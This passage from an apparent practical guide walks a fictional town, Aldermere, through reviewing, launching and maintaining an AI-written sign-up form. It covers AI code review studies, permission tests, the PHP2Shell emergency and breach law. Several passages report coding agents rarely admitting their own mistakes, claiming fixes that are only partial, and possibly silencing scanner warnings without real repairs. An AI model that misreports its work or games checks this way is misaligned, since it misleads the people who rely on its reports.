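Models are fairly good at recognizing flaws in short pieces of code. Agents rarely report their own mistakes unprompted, but they identified about 70 percent of them when Sun and colleagues asked for a review. In a similar test in *Broken by Default*, models recognized 70 of 89 flawed pieces of code that they had written. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* tested models on 56 flaws in code that GPT models had written for real developers. GPT-4.1 detected 46 and GPT-5 detected 44. All the code in these tests was flawed, so the results don't show how often models flag sound code by mistake.

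Finding a flaw somewhere in a whole application is much harder. Duarte and colleagues also gave their 30 cases to an AI agent with a general request to audit the code, and it found 3. The agent could take up to 200 steps but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it considered the job finished. A typical application had 220 *routes*, the addresses at which a program accepts requests. The agent chose which parts to read as it went and kept no record of what it had skipped.

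The same model found 19 of the 30 flaws when it used the researchers' system, ABSENTIA, which first lists every route. For each route, the model states what the route must guarantee and tries to describe a request that would break the guarantee. Going route by route accounted for nearly all the improvement, and a stronger model found only a few more flaws. Aldermere's form has about a dozen routes, so an undirected review would probably miss less than it did in these large applications, but the analyst can copy the method in an afternoon.

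A model can also mistake code that resembles a permission check for one that works. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined 69 known access control flaws, each in one function that handles requests. A model that audited the code by itself reported 46.7 percent of them. When the model instead listed the data that each function touches and the checks that supposedly protect it, and an ordinary program traced whether each check really applied, the combination reported 85.2 percent. A small team doesn't have such a program, but somebody should still investigate any page the model reports as open and test the pages it reports as protected.

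About half of what AI reviewers report is wrong or unprovable. A second model confirmed 51 percent of the reports from ABSENTIA, and a human security reviewer confirmed 42 percent of a sample. In the audit of live applications by Deng and colleagues, 56 percent of the 2,125 separate possible flaws held up when checked. An AI agent made about 90 percent of the rejections after trying to demonstrate each flaw harmlessly. A model can therefore do much of the sorting, although it may discard some real flaws.

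The computing is cheap. The whole audit used about 14 million tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for) per application. That would cost between $4 and $17 at the prices Duarte and colleagues paid for an open-weight model. Leading commercial models cost more.

It is less clear whether the reviewer should be a different model from the one that wrote the code. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written work, a third of which were code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the original model plus one by a different model found 56.7 percent of the errors, compared with 42.7 percent for two reviews by the original model. But two reviews by a strong different model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the reviewer's ability may matter more than whether it is a different model. A small, cheap reviewer did no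 better than the original model. Song also cites an earlier experiment in which a second round of review by the same model produced 62 percent more false alarms and found no additional errors. Aldermere should have two capable models each review the code once, rather than repeatedly asking one model to recheck it.

*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) points out that judging a change unsafe and identifying the actual flaw are different achievements that need to be measured separately. For each report, the analyst therefore asks which page has the problem, which visitor could misuse it and what that visitor would get. If the answer is vague, the analyst counts the report as undecided.

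### Letting a model repair what it finds

Surikov also tested an automatic process for finding and repairing flaws in the code that the Claude models wrote for the 26 Python tasks. CodeQL and Bandit scanned each first draft while a second copy of the same model reviewed it. The process then sent findings to the first model for repair, along with background on each type of flaw, such as past examples and the usual remedy. One version sent only the AI reviewer's findings, and the other also included the scanners' findings. The scanners then checked the result.

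Scanner findings fell by 42 percent in the first version and 57 percent in the second. Even with the best-performing model, Sonnet 4.6, about a quarter of the results had at least one finding after the second version. Between 15 and 22 percent of repairs introduced a new type of finding.

The 57 percent figure probably overstates the benefit. The model received reports from the same scanners that later checked its work, so some of its changes may have removed warnings without fixing the underlying flaws. Surikov counted every scanner finding as a flaw and didn't measure how many were false alarms. The experiment also didn't test whether the repaired code still worked. Surikov cites another system, SAST-Genius, in which a model sorts a scanner's reports. It removed 91 percent of the false alarms, but that figure alone doesn't show how many real flaws the model also dismissed.

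Agents repair fewer flaws in harder tests. *SecProbe* (2026) gave agents 353 tasks that required finding and repairing flaws in existing projects. The best combination of model and tools fully succeeded in 28.33 percent of runs. Average scores rose in every setup, so agents often fixed part of a problem. Partial repairs are awkward for a small team, because the agent reports that it has fixed the flaw and the page still works. Aldermere needs to repeat its tests after every repair, including those the form had already passed.

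### The UK government's 2026 exercises

Public bodies have also tried AI review on their own systems. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly sessions in which staff from nine British government organizations used leading AI models to review the government's public code. In a month, they recorded 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that could have let strangers bypass logins or reach data. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that any of the 407 had been exploited.

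*UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) has a slightly misleading title, because some of the findings were known problems that other safeguards already covered. Still, all of the code had gone through extensive checks before publication, and the AI models found serious flaws afterward. Nobody has shown that AI wrote the flawed code.

The teams chose their own methods. One ran free scanners first, gave the ranked results to a model as leads, and had a final stage confirm each finding. Another used six AI stages in sequence, each challenging the one before, and then a person checked every line. The organizers concluded that a well-structured process mattered more than the choice of model, which agrees with the ABSENTIA results.

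The exercise cost £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 per finding, not counting the time of the specialists who sorted and repaired the findings. A second exercise, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that this time is the larger cost. AISI spent two weeks testing a copy of its own research platform that held no real data. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that the easiest method to start was to point a coding agent at the source code and ask for a security review. This method produced the most reports labeled "high" or "critical", but many were minor or impossible to exploit. Only the most experienced engineers could tell which, so this method took the most human time.

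AISI got clearer results when agents, or a researcher working with one, tried to reach forbidden data on the running copy. One model found a serious chain of five weaknesses for under £150. Aldermere has no experienced engineers to sort through dozens of alarming reports, so it should keep its AI review narrow and put more hours into testing the running form.

### Testing permissions with two ordinary accounts

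In a permission test, people log in as different users, try various actions, and check whether the system allows or blocks each one as it should. The test works regardless of how the code looks, and the manual part requires no programming.

Aldermere sets up two accounts on the test copy, one for an invented council member who is on the access list and one for an invented lifeguard who has a town login but no reason to use the form. Administrator accounts would be useless for this test because they can open everything. The testers also try each action while logged out.

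The permissions table covers eight kinds of information and four actions (read, add, change and delete), which makes 32 combinations for each of the three visitors, or 96 in total. The table says the form should refuse 74 of these. An agent can write a program that tries all 96 on the test copy and lists every result that differs from the table. The generalist starts a new session and gives the agent the table itself, because the agent that wrote the rules may have misunderstood the table and could repeat the mistake in the test.

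The test also has to be able to fail, so the generalist removes one rule from the test copy and runs the program again. If the program still reports no problem, it isn't testing that rule. The clerk then checks that real clerks can still do their work, since a form that refused everyone would also refuse all 74 and pass the test.

The team tries this only on its own test copy. The same attempts could expose or alter residents' records on the live form, and they may be illegal on somebody else's system.

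### Why working code gets too much trust

The early experiments on AI assistants and security were small. Perry and colleagues tested 47 people and found that those with an assistant wrote less secure code and trusted it more. Sandoval and colleagues tested 58 students and found at most 10 percent more critical security bugs among those with an assistant. Asare and colleagues tested 25 people and found that GitHub Copilot improved security only on more complex problems.

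*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reviews these studies and adds a newer one with 44 professional developers. Each developer did one security task with Copilot and another without it. Copilot helped them write working code, but it made no significant difference to the code's security. The developers knew that the researchers would judge security, yet only two mentioned it in their requests to Copilot, and many believed that their insecure code was secure. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, so the study is weak evidence about the code that current agents write, but developers may still be overconfident when they use a better model.

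People also seem to trust security-critical AI code about as much as routine code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) found this in a small study of professional engineers, whose tools didn't indicate which code was riskier. Aldermere's clerk should therefore spend more time on the page with the phone numbers than on the thank-you page, even if both look equally finished.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of changes per developer within a year, and the company reached it in ten months using AI. The share of changes that developers later undid, known as *reverts*, fell slightly, which some people find reassuring.

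Reverts are a poor measure of security. Developers undo a change when they notice that it causes trouble, and a missing permission check causes no trouble for ordinary users. Moltbook's pages, for example, all loaded normally while its database was open. If somebody finds such a flaw months later, the developers will usually add a fix and leave the original change in place, so it never counts as a revert. He et al. warn that reverts miss defects and incidents, and that their share of all changes shrinks as the number of changes grows.

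Human review at the company also declined. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review grew from about 19 to 84 percent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend across 224 organizations. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of the early-2024 rate for changes made with AI, and to 46 percent for other changes. These companies could be letting more flaws through without affecting their revert rates.

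A town's equivalent of the revert rate is the number of complaints. If nobody complains about Aldermere's form in its first month, that shows people can sign up, but not that their phone numbers are safe.

### A 16-hour review of the sign-up form

The three employees spread the work over two weeks. The hours in the table are staff hours, so a one-hour meeting of two people counts as two hours.

| Hour | Work | Who | Result in Aldermere |
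|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scan the code and its history for secrets, then check the packages | Generalist | An old test database password in the history, and an alert about ESLint |
| 2 | Run static analysis and read the injection alerts | Generalist | One real flaw: residents' text enters the event log unfiltered |
| 3 | Sort the other alerts | Generalist | 13 false alarms |
| 4 | First AI model reviews each route against the permissions table | Analyst | Four reports |
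| 5 | Second AI model does the same | Analyst | Three reports, two of them new |
| 6 | Sort the AI reports | Analyst | Two of six hold up: the log flaw, and a nightly cleanup that deletes names but keeps phone numbers |
| 7 | Set up the accounts and have an agent write the permission test | Generalist | A test of 96 combinations |
| 8 | Run the test and make sure it can fail | Generalist | All 96 match the table |
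| 9–10 | Try every page by hand with both accounts and logged out | Clerk | The council member can open the print page, which shows phone numbers |
| 11–12 | Go through logins and permissions with a volunteer programmer | Generalist and analyst | Staff stay logged in for 30 days, even on the shared front-counter computer |
| 13–14 | Make repairs | Analyst | Four repairs and a new test password |
| 15 | Repeat all the automatic checks and the print-page test | Generalist and clerk | No new problems |
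| 16 | Write a one-page record and decide | Analyst and town manager | Approved |

The print page has the most serious flaw, and every earlier check missed it. The page had a login check, so the scanner did not flag it. The AI reviews and the automatic test both worked from a list of routes that the agent had written, and the agent had left the print page off. ABSENTIA missed 3 of its 30 flaws in the same way, because the faulty routes were not on its list. The clerk found the page because clerks use it to print a list before every meeting.

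Two of the 16 hours are for repairs, which plans often leave out. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre also distinguishes finding problems from fixing them.

The team agrees on its rules for stopping the release before the first hour, since it is harder to be strict once the council has announced a date. The form doesn't launch if:

1. Any visitor can read, add, change or delete something that the permissions table doesn't allow.
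2. A secret that has appeared in the code still works.
3. A package in the live form has a serious published flaw, and the town hasn't installed the fix.
4. Nobody has settled whether a report about injection, logins or permissions is real.
5. Anybody has changed the code since the last full round of automatic checks.
6. The clerk hasn't finished the permission test, or the town manager hasn't approved the form in writing.

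Other flaws, such as the one in ESLint, can wait if the record gives a date for repairing them.

The print page broke the first rule in hour 9. If the team had run out of time to repair it, the town would have used the paper sheet at the next meeting and postponed the launch. If a feature breaks a rule again after its repair, the team removes it, because repeated failures suggest that nobody, including the agent, understands how it works.

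### If only four hours are available

With four hours, Aldermere should first make the form smaller by dropping the phone number field and giving council members a printed list instead of a login. That leaves seven kinds of information and two kinds of visitor to test, the lifeguard and somebody who isn't logged in, so the number of combinations falls from 96 to 56. These changes also remove the data that the print page exposed.

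| Time | Work |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Secret scan and dependency scan |
| 30 minutes | Static analysis, reading only the injection alerts |
| 30 minutes | One AI model reviews the staff pages, route by route |
| 2 hours | The clerk and the generalist spend an hour together on the permission test, by hand |
| 30 minutes | Record and decision |

The team still spends half the available time on the permission test because access control failures were the most common flaw in the audit of live applications, and the quicker checks are worst at finding them. It goes without the second AI model and the outside programmer, and doesn't sort the less urgent alerts. The record lists these gaps so the manager knows what the approval doesn't cover.

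The rules for stopping the release stay the same, but this schedule leaves no time for repairs. If the clerk finds one page that shows an email address to the lifeguard, the form stays offline until somebody has time to fix the page and repeat the checks.

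## Launching, patching and responding to breaches

Aldermere's town manager has approved the sign-up form, and the clerk wants residents to use it before the next council meeting. The review covered the form as it is now, but after the launch, staff will leave, software packages will become outdated and strangers will probe the form for flaws. The town therefore has to decide who will maintain the form and how to manage if it is down for a day.

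### What must exist on launch day

| Needed | Aldermere's arrangement | How the team tests it |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner | The town clerk, with the town manager as deputy | Both have agreed in writing |
| An off switch | The clerk, the manager and both employees may each use it without asking anyone | The clerk switches the form off and on again |
| Backups | A nightly copy in a separate account, deleted after 14 days | The generalist restores a copy that holds only invented residents |
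| Logs | Times of logins, changes and refused requests, kept for 90 days outside the form | The analyst does three things on the form and finds all three in the log |
| A fallback | The paper sheet, and a phone number on the printed agenda | The clerk runs one meeting on paper |
| An address for reporting flaws | A mailbox that both employees read | The volunteer programmer sends a test message and times the reply |

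The owner decides whether the form stays online, asks the council for money when the form needs repairs, and makes sure somebody reads the alerts. The owner doesn't need to understand the code to do this.

An off switch that removes only the web page may leave the program and the database behind it accepting requests. Aldermere's switch stops all three, and it sits in the hosting account so that it still works if the form is broken.

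In the restore test, the generalist loads the backup into a new database. All the invented residents are there, but the row rules are missing because the backup contained only the data. If the town had restored it in a hurry, it would have put an open database online. The launch sheet now includes a step to repeat the permission test after every restore.

The logs should record who opened the speakers' list and when, but not the phone numbers on it, because a log containing the numbers would be a second list to protect.

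Many organizations publish their address for reporting flaws in a small text file called security.txt, which researchers know to look for. OpenAI's file gives an email address, a reporting page and a link to its disclosure policy. A town needs only an email address, an expiry date for the file, and a sentence on its website promising not to pursue people who report a flaw in good faith. Somebody also needs to read the mailbox, since even CISA left warnings about its leaked keys unanswered.

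### When the only person who understands the system leaves

Suppose the analyst takes a job with the county six months after the launch. The form keeps working, so nobody worries about it until a package needs an urgent fix. Then the generalist has to change a program that an agent wrote for someone else.

AI tools make part of this easier. Kemper (2025), in *When the Vibes Are Off*, notes that coding agents can explain a program's logic to their users. A new employee can ask an agent what each page does and have it install an update the same afternoon. To do the same for the 2013 permit lookup, the town might have had to track down the contractor.

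But the analyst may never have understood the code either, so calling the county may not help. Kemper also warns that vibe-coded programs tend to be much longer than human-written ones, and that an agent can produce documentation that looks right but doesn't match the program. Agents have improved since that September 2025 essay, but they still can't recover a reason that nobody wrote down. The code may show that council members can't open the phone numbers, but not whether the clerk asked for that or the agent happened to build it that way.

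After a system's maintainer leaves, AI probably makes small repairs easier but makes it harder to judge whether a repair is right, though nobody appears to have measured either effect in a small government. The permissions table, the secrets register and the list of approved packages are therefore more useful to a successor than a long description generated from the code.

The team rehearses the handover before the launch. The generalist installs one update using only the written notes, while the analyst watches and says nothing. It goes well until the hosting service sends the login code to the analyst's phone. Each administrator now has a separate login and receives their own codes.

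When either employee leaves, the other closes their accounts and replaces every secret they knew. If the town can't name someone to take over within a month, the clerk switches the form off and goes back to paper. Volunteer groups need this rule even more, because a volunteer can stop answering messages without formally leaving.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind WordPress, Drupal and many other systems for running websites. On October 20, 2026, its developers announced two critical flaws, which researchers called PHP2Shell, and told users to prepare for an update. An attacker could use the flaws to take over a web server without a password.

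The flaws had been in PHP for decades, so AI coding tools didn't cause them. Wiz, one of several organizations credited with discovering them, said that exploiting them took a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve" and that leading AI models had made it much easier. Krebs (2026) reports in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that the flaws affected every server running PHP 5.4 or later. OpenAI had spent two months coordinating repairs with researchers and security companies.

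The fix came out at about 13:45 GMT on Wednesday, nearly a day after the announcement. The FBI recommended that operators take their websites offline if they couldn't update them immediately, according to AP's *Websites struggle after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026). Japan's prime minister gave similar advice.

Many governments took websites offline rather than wait for the fix. Reuters' *Govt Websites Go Dark After AI-Discovered Flaw Sparks Security Scramble* (2026) lists the Dutch, French, Danish and Finnish governments among them, and Reuters' *Factbox-Websites taken offline over PHP risks* (2026) adds schools and hospitals. The Dutch cybersecurity agency took down its own website as a precaution. Edinburgh's council website went offline on Wednesday afternoon (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Edinburgh city council website taken offline as critical cybersecurity flaw forces shutdowns*).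 The British prime minister's office said some limited services might be unavailable, but no large critical ones. Finland's government website came back the next day with some content missing, which is a good reason to test backups.

Small American governments mostly depended on their suppliers, as Fairfax did on Granicus. Also on Wednesday, the website of Quincy, Florida, went offline after its host, CivicPlus, identified a potential vulnerability, according to WTXL's *Quincy city website offline after security issue impacts hosting provider* (2026). The website of Corvallis, Oregon, which also runs on an outside company's platform, was down from 8 a.m. until about 3 p.m., according to The Corvallis Advocate's *The City of Corvallis Website was Down for Hours Today* (2026). The date alone doesn't prove that PHP caused every one of these outages.

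A town also had to know who was responsible for its copy of PHP. Wordfence, which makes a security add-on for WordPress, warned that WordPress's automatic updates would not install the fix, because PHP is installed separately on the server. It told site owners to find out who updates PHP for them, as CNBC's *Government websites in Europe and elsewhere go dark as software flaw* (2026) reports. Alaska News' *Fixes are out for serious flaws in software behind dozens of Alaska* (2026) found signs of PHP on 17 of 44 city and borough homepages. A homepage doesn't show whether its host has installed an update, so even the towns could find out only by asking the host.

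PHP's developers fixed only version 8.2 and newer, so sites on older versions had no simple update to install. A researcher at the security company Detectify estimated that roughly half of PHP websites ran older versions (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*). Owners of those sites had to move to a newer version, which can break old pages, or find a supplier that fixes old versions itself.

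### Whether going offline was worth it

The attacks were less successful than people had feared. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, counted millions of attempts, but on October 22 German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Unit 42 linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws and then withdrew the claim, and the best evidence of successful attacks came on October 24 from a researcher's decoy servers (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*).

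On October 26, CISA added the flaws to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies until that Thursday to patch them. CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation, so the listing doesn't prove that any attack succeeded. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) also cites a count by the company Censys, in which more than 10 million of 42 million PHP services had the fix by October 27, apparently leaving about three-quarters without it.

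In hindsight, most websites that stayed online for that first day were probably fine. The FBI's advice still made sense, because nobody knew on Wednesday how hard the flaws would be to exploit, and a day offline harms a town much less than a stranger controlling its server. The harm from going offline depends on the fallback, so it may be much greater for a hospital that takes appointments online than for a town that can post its agenda on the library door.

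The emergency also didn't end with one update. In late November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a related flaw that could again let an attacker run code on a server.

### Why faster discovery leaves less time to patch

Attackers can work out what a fix corrected by comparing the old code with the new code. AI makes this faster and lets less skilled people try it, as Springer showed with Georgia's ballot records.

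A town is exposed from the day attackers have a working attack until the day it installs the fix. If attackers have a working attack *x* days after the fix is released and the town installs the fix after *p* days, the town is exposed for *p* − *x* days, or not at all if it patches first.

| When attackers are ready | Town patches after 3 days | Town patches after 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days after the fix | Not exposed | Not exposed |
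| 4 days after the fix | Not exposed | 6 days |
| 4 days before the fix | 7 days | 14 days |

A team that took ten days to patch used to be safe from most flaws of the kind in the top row. The PHP case fits the middle row best, because several experts had found ways to exploit the flaws by the Sunday after the fix. Someone predicted on the day of the release that most attackers could use AI to build a working attack in under an hour, but that prediction was too pessimistic in this case.

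The bottom row describes flaws that attackers can use before a fix exists. OpenAI said that AI appeared to have found the PHP flaws before any attacker did. But *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit them to October 17, four days before the fix. Both accounts can be true if information about the flaws leaked during the two months of repairs. A town in this situation can't protect itself by patching quickly, but being able to switch the system off can help.

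In *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery* (Quinlan, 2026), Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that supports state and local governments, says that published vulnerabilities rose from about 4,274 in October 2025 to 17,060 in October 2026. Rose attributes the increase to more people and better AI tools looking for flaws, not to worse software, and says that about 90 percent of the vulnerabilities can't be exploited in practice.

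If the share was also 90 percent a year earlier, the number of exploitable flaws rose from about 430 a month to about 1,700. Suppose 1 in 2,000 of all published flaws is in something Aldermere runs, and each takes 20 minutes to investigate. The work would grow from about 45 minutes a month to nearly three hours. The generalist can manage that, but only by giving up something else or running less software.

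Finding flaws faster should eventually make widely used software safer, because each repaired flaw is one fewer for an attacker to find. In the meantime, the benefit goes to those who install the repairs. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which announces a program to help volunteer maintainers fix flaws, concedes that "discovery alone does not protect users." A consultant at the security company GuidePoint told Alspach that large organizations patch immediately and that smaller ones without a security budget would suffer most.

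### More outages, and fallbacks that fail

Rose told governments in November to treat outages as a "new normal." Many had just lost their email, and some their shared files, when Microsoft's services failed. An administrative problem, not an attack, caused that outage, but a town that keeps its emergency contact list in its email account can't read the list in either case.

Phones can go down along with the computers. In October, Jefferson County, Missouri, took its network and phones offline after a security threat and canceled two public meetings, according to DysruptionHub's *Suspected cyberattack disrupts Jefferson County, Missouri, transactions* (2026). Aldermere therefore prints a second number on its agenda, for a cell phone that doesn't use the town's network.

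A fallback sometimes requires a change in the rules. When Big Spring, Texas, could not take water-bill payments electronically, it waived late fees, according to DysruptionHub's *Suspected cyber incident disrupts water-bill payments in Big Spring, Texas* (2026). Aldermere's council usually closes its speakers' list at noon, but it agrees in advance to take names at the door whenever the form is offline.

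Some outages last for weeks. Connor Heaton (2026), writing for the National League of Cities, reports that a criminal group's attack in early 2025 closed Cleveland Municipal Court completely for a week, disrupted it for more than three weeks and left it without a website for almost a month. A paper sheet works for a month, but if a clerk has to retype it into a spreadsheet after every meeting, the clerk will need extra hours. Nobody has shown that AI-written code caused any of the outages in Missouri, Texas or Cleveland.

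### What outside help remains

American towns have less federal help than they had two years ago. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the Center for Internet Security, used to send warnings and answer emergency calls free for any state or local government. Its federal funding ended on September 30, 2025, and it now charges membership fees that rise with an organization's budget. It still operates, and Rose's team briefed state and local officials on the November outages. A sister center for election offices lost its federal funding earlier in 2025.

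| Help | Who can get it | Cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's vulnerability scanning | US governments at every level and operators of critical infrastructure | Free | Finds known flaws in systems that face the internet, not missing permissions |
| MS-ISAC | US state, local, tribal and territorial governments | Annual fee | A small town may not be able to justify the fee |
| Federal cybersecurity grants | Local governments, through their state | The state or town pays a share | Congress funded the main program only for fiscal years 2022 to 2025 |
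| University clinics | Usually nonprofits, towns and small businesses nearby | Free | Students follow the academic calendar |
| Volunteer response teams | Public bodies in states that have a team, such as Ohio, Michigan and Wisconsin | Usually free | Most concentrate on emergencies |
| State-run services | Depends on the state | Often free | Some cover only counties or certain tools |

CISA's scanning is the easiest to start with. A town signs up, lists its internet addresses and gets regular reports. The scan would probably detect an outdated web server, but it couldn't have found the print page that showed phone numbers to council members. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, so a town should sign up well before an election and check that the reports arrive.

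The main grant program, the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, set aside $1 billion over four years. States had to pass at least 80 percent of the money to local governments, and the share that recipients had to contribute rose from 10 to 40 percent. Some states may still have money to distribute from earlier years. Smaller federal programs serve particular needs. Alaska News reported in the summer of 2026 that 59 rural villages would get federal money to protect their power systems.

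At university cybersecurity clinics, such as those at the University of California, Berkeley, and MIT, students assess an organization's security under a teacher's supervision. Clinics suit a form like Aldermere's because they could do the outside review that the town got from one volunteer programmer, if the town asks a semester ahead. They can't provide urgent help at night or during the summer break.

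Several other countries offer more to every public body. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs Early Warning, a free service that alerts any registered British organization to signs of an attack on its network. Hundreds of Dutch municipalities share a team of security specialists through their national association, and Australia's cyber agency has a free 24-hour hotline. Aldermere can't use any of these, but its state could copy the Dutch model.

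A town can also pay a contractor, though this doesn't remove the risk. In Louisiana, the St. George Fire Protection District is suing a Baton Rouge cybersecurity firm after the discovery that hackers had gained access to the district's network and were waiting to attack later, according to GovTech's *Louisiana Fire District Sues Cybersecurity Firm After Hack* (2026). The claims against the firm are allegations, and a break-in alone doesn't prove that a contractor did poor work. Whoever was at fault, a lawsuit can at best recover money after the break-in.

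A contract should therefore name the systems the contractor watches, the hours when someone watches them, how soon the contractor must report a problem, and who keeps the logs. Homer Electric, an Alaskan utility, pays another company to host and secure its website and uses outside tools to check that the company has fixed the site's flaws. Aldermere can check more cheaply by asking its website host each quarter which version of PHP it runs.

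### Who answers for a failure

The town is accountable to its residents for the form, whatever tool was used to write the code. When Singapore's regulator investigated the Bee Cheng Hiang mailing, it dealt with the company that had used the AI tool. The terms of such tools also usually make customers responsible for checking the output.

*Breach notification* is a legal duty to tell people, and often a regulator, that somebody may have obtained their data. Every US state has such a law, though some treat public bodies separately. Most of these laws apply when a name leaks with something like a Social Security number, a bank account number or a password. A leak of names and phone numbers from Aldermere's form often wouldn't qualify. The town plans to tell the speakers anyway, because a resident who gets a threatening call after opposing a rezoning will want to know how the caller got the number.

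Many states also require local governments to report attacks to a state agency, whether or not personal data leaked. The deadline is 48 hours in Texas, 72 hours in New York and seven days in Ohio. The town attorney should put the right deadline and phone number on the launch sheet so that staff don't have to look up the statute during an emergency.

The United States has no general cybersecurity law for software products, including code that nobody reviewed. Kemper points instead to sector-specific rules, contracts and lawsuits for damages. To hold a town liable for negligence, a person generally has to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused harm. Many states also limit lawsuits against local governments. It isn't settled what reasonable care means when an AI agent wrote the code and no employee could read it.

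Aldermere's record of its 16-hour review would help its case, because it shows what three people checked and what they repaired. A risk assessment that an agent wrote and nobody read would help much less. Kemper calls this "vibe compliance" and argues that it leaves the risk unchanged. Kemper also admits in the same essay that fear of lawsuits hasn't made software companies very careful.

European rules are stricter, and several dates fall close together:

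| EU rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | Almost anyone who handles personal data, including towns | Tell the regulator about a breach within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put people at risk, and tell the people affected if the risk is high | Since May 2018 |
| NIS2 Directive | National and many regional public bodies, and local ones if the country chooses | Send a first warning about a significant incident within 24 hours | National laws were due by October 2024 |
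| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and devices sold in the EU | Report actively exploited flaws within 24 hours | Since September 11, 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | The same makers | Design products securely, assess risks and supply security updates, generally for at least five years | From December 11, 2027 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, now including software | Pay for certain harm from defects, such as injury or destroyed personal data | Products sold from December 9, 2026 |

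If Aldermere were in the EU, data protection rules would cover even a list of names and phone numbers. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for reporting breaches from 72 to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, but the current rules apply until such a change takes effect.

The Cyber Resilience Act mostly wouldn't apply to a form that a town builds for its own website, because the town isn't selling a product. If the town licensed the form to its neighbors for a fee, it might count as a manufacturer, with duties that last for years. A small team should get legal advice before charging others for software it built.

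### The first 72 hours, a week before an election

It's 9 a.m. on the Tuesday before Election Day. A public notice describes a critical flaw in the software that runs Aldermere's main website, which includes the polling-place lookup. The fix will come out tomorrow. The sign-up form is hosted elsewhere and, according to its software inventory, doesn't use the affected software.

If the town leaves the website up, a stranger might take it over and post false polling places, but taking it down would deprive residents of the lookup in the week they need it most. Aldermere can avoid most of this conflict because the lookup is only a page and a fixed file. The generalist keeps a spare copy at a different host, and the town controls its own web address, so it can send visitors to the copy.

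| Hours | Work | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Check the inventory, call the website's host and start a written log of every decision | Generalist |
| 1–2 | Switch the website off and send visitors to the spare copy | Clerk and generalist |
| 2–4 | Check addresses from every precinct on the spare copy, tell the county election office and publish a notice | Analyst and clerk |
| 4–10 | Save the website's logs and a full copy of it, then look for new files, changed pages and unknown accounts | Generalist |
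| 10–24 | Go home, with one person reachable by phone | Both employees, in turns |
| 24–32 | Get the host to install the fix and confirm the version number in writing | Generalist |
| 32–48 | Compare the website with a clean backup, replace its secrets, repeat the precinct check and reopen it | Generalist and analyst |
| 48–72 | Watch the logs, decide whether the law requires any notices and put off all other changes until after the election | Both employees, the manager and the attorney |

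The team saves the logs before repairing anything, because a repair can erase the traces of a break-in. The plan includes a night off because two tired people are likely to restore the wrong backup.

The town publishes a notice within four hours, though it knows little by then. *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes how equipment problems in New York and Florida on Election Day in 2026 led to unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote. Aldermere's notice reads: "We have taken our main website offline because of a flaw that affects many websites. Your polling place has not changed. You can look it up on this page or call the county election office." It doesn't promise that nobody got in, because the generalist hasn't finished checking. On Wednesday, the clerk adds what the check found.

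The spare copy keeps the town's usual web address. During the November outages, criminals set up lookalike addresses that spread malicious software, so a new address would have made residents suspicious or taught them to trust the wrong one. An address ending in .gov helps, since only governments can get one. It is free in the United States, but moving a website and its mailboxes takes time that small offices often don't have, as Shur (2026) describes in *Hundreds of Wisconsin election offices not using cybersecurity best practices*.

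If the generalist finds an unknown administrator account on Tuesday afternoon, the website stays offline past Election Day and the town uses the spare copy instead. The manager calls the state's cybersecurity agency, the FBI and the town's insurer, and the attorney notes the time, because the reporting deadlines may have started. Nobody deletes the account until someone with experience has looked at it. After the election, the host rebuilds the website from a backup made before the account appeared.

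If the flaw had been in the sign-up form instead, the clerk would have switched the form off and put out the paper sheet, and both employees could have gone home at five.

The town should expect heavy traffic on Election Day. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services*, reports that one state election office saw five spikes in visits to its ballot drop-box locator that day, as well as failed attempts to hack its online services. A spike can come from an attack or from voters looking up information on their lunch break, and a fixed page handles either better than a database does. The clerk also has a printed list of every street and polling place beside the phone.
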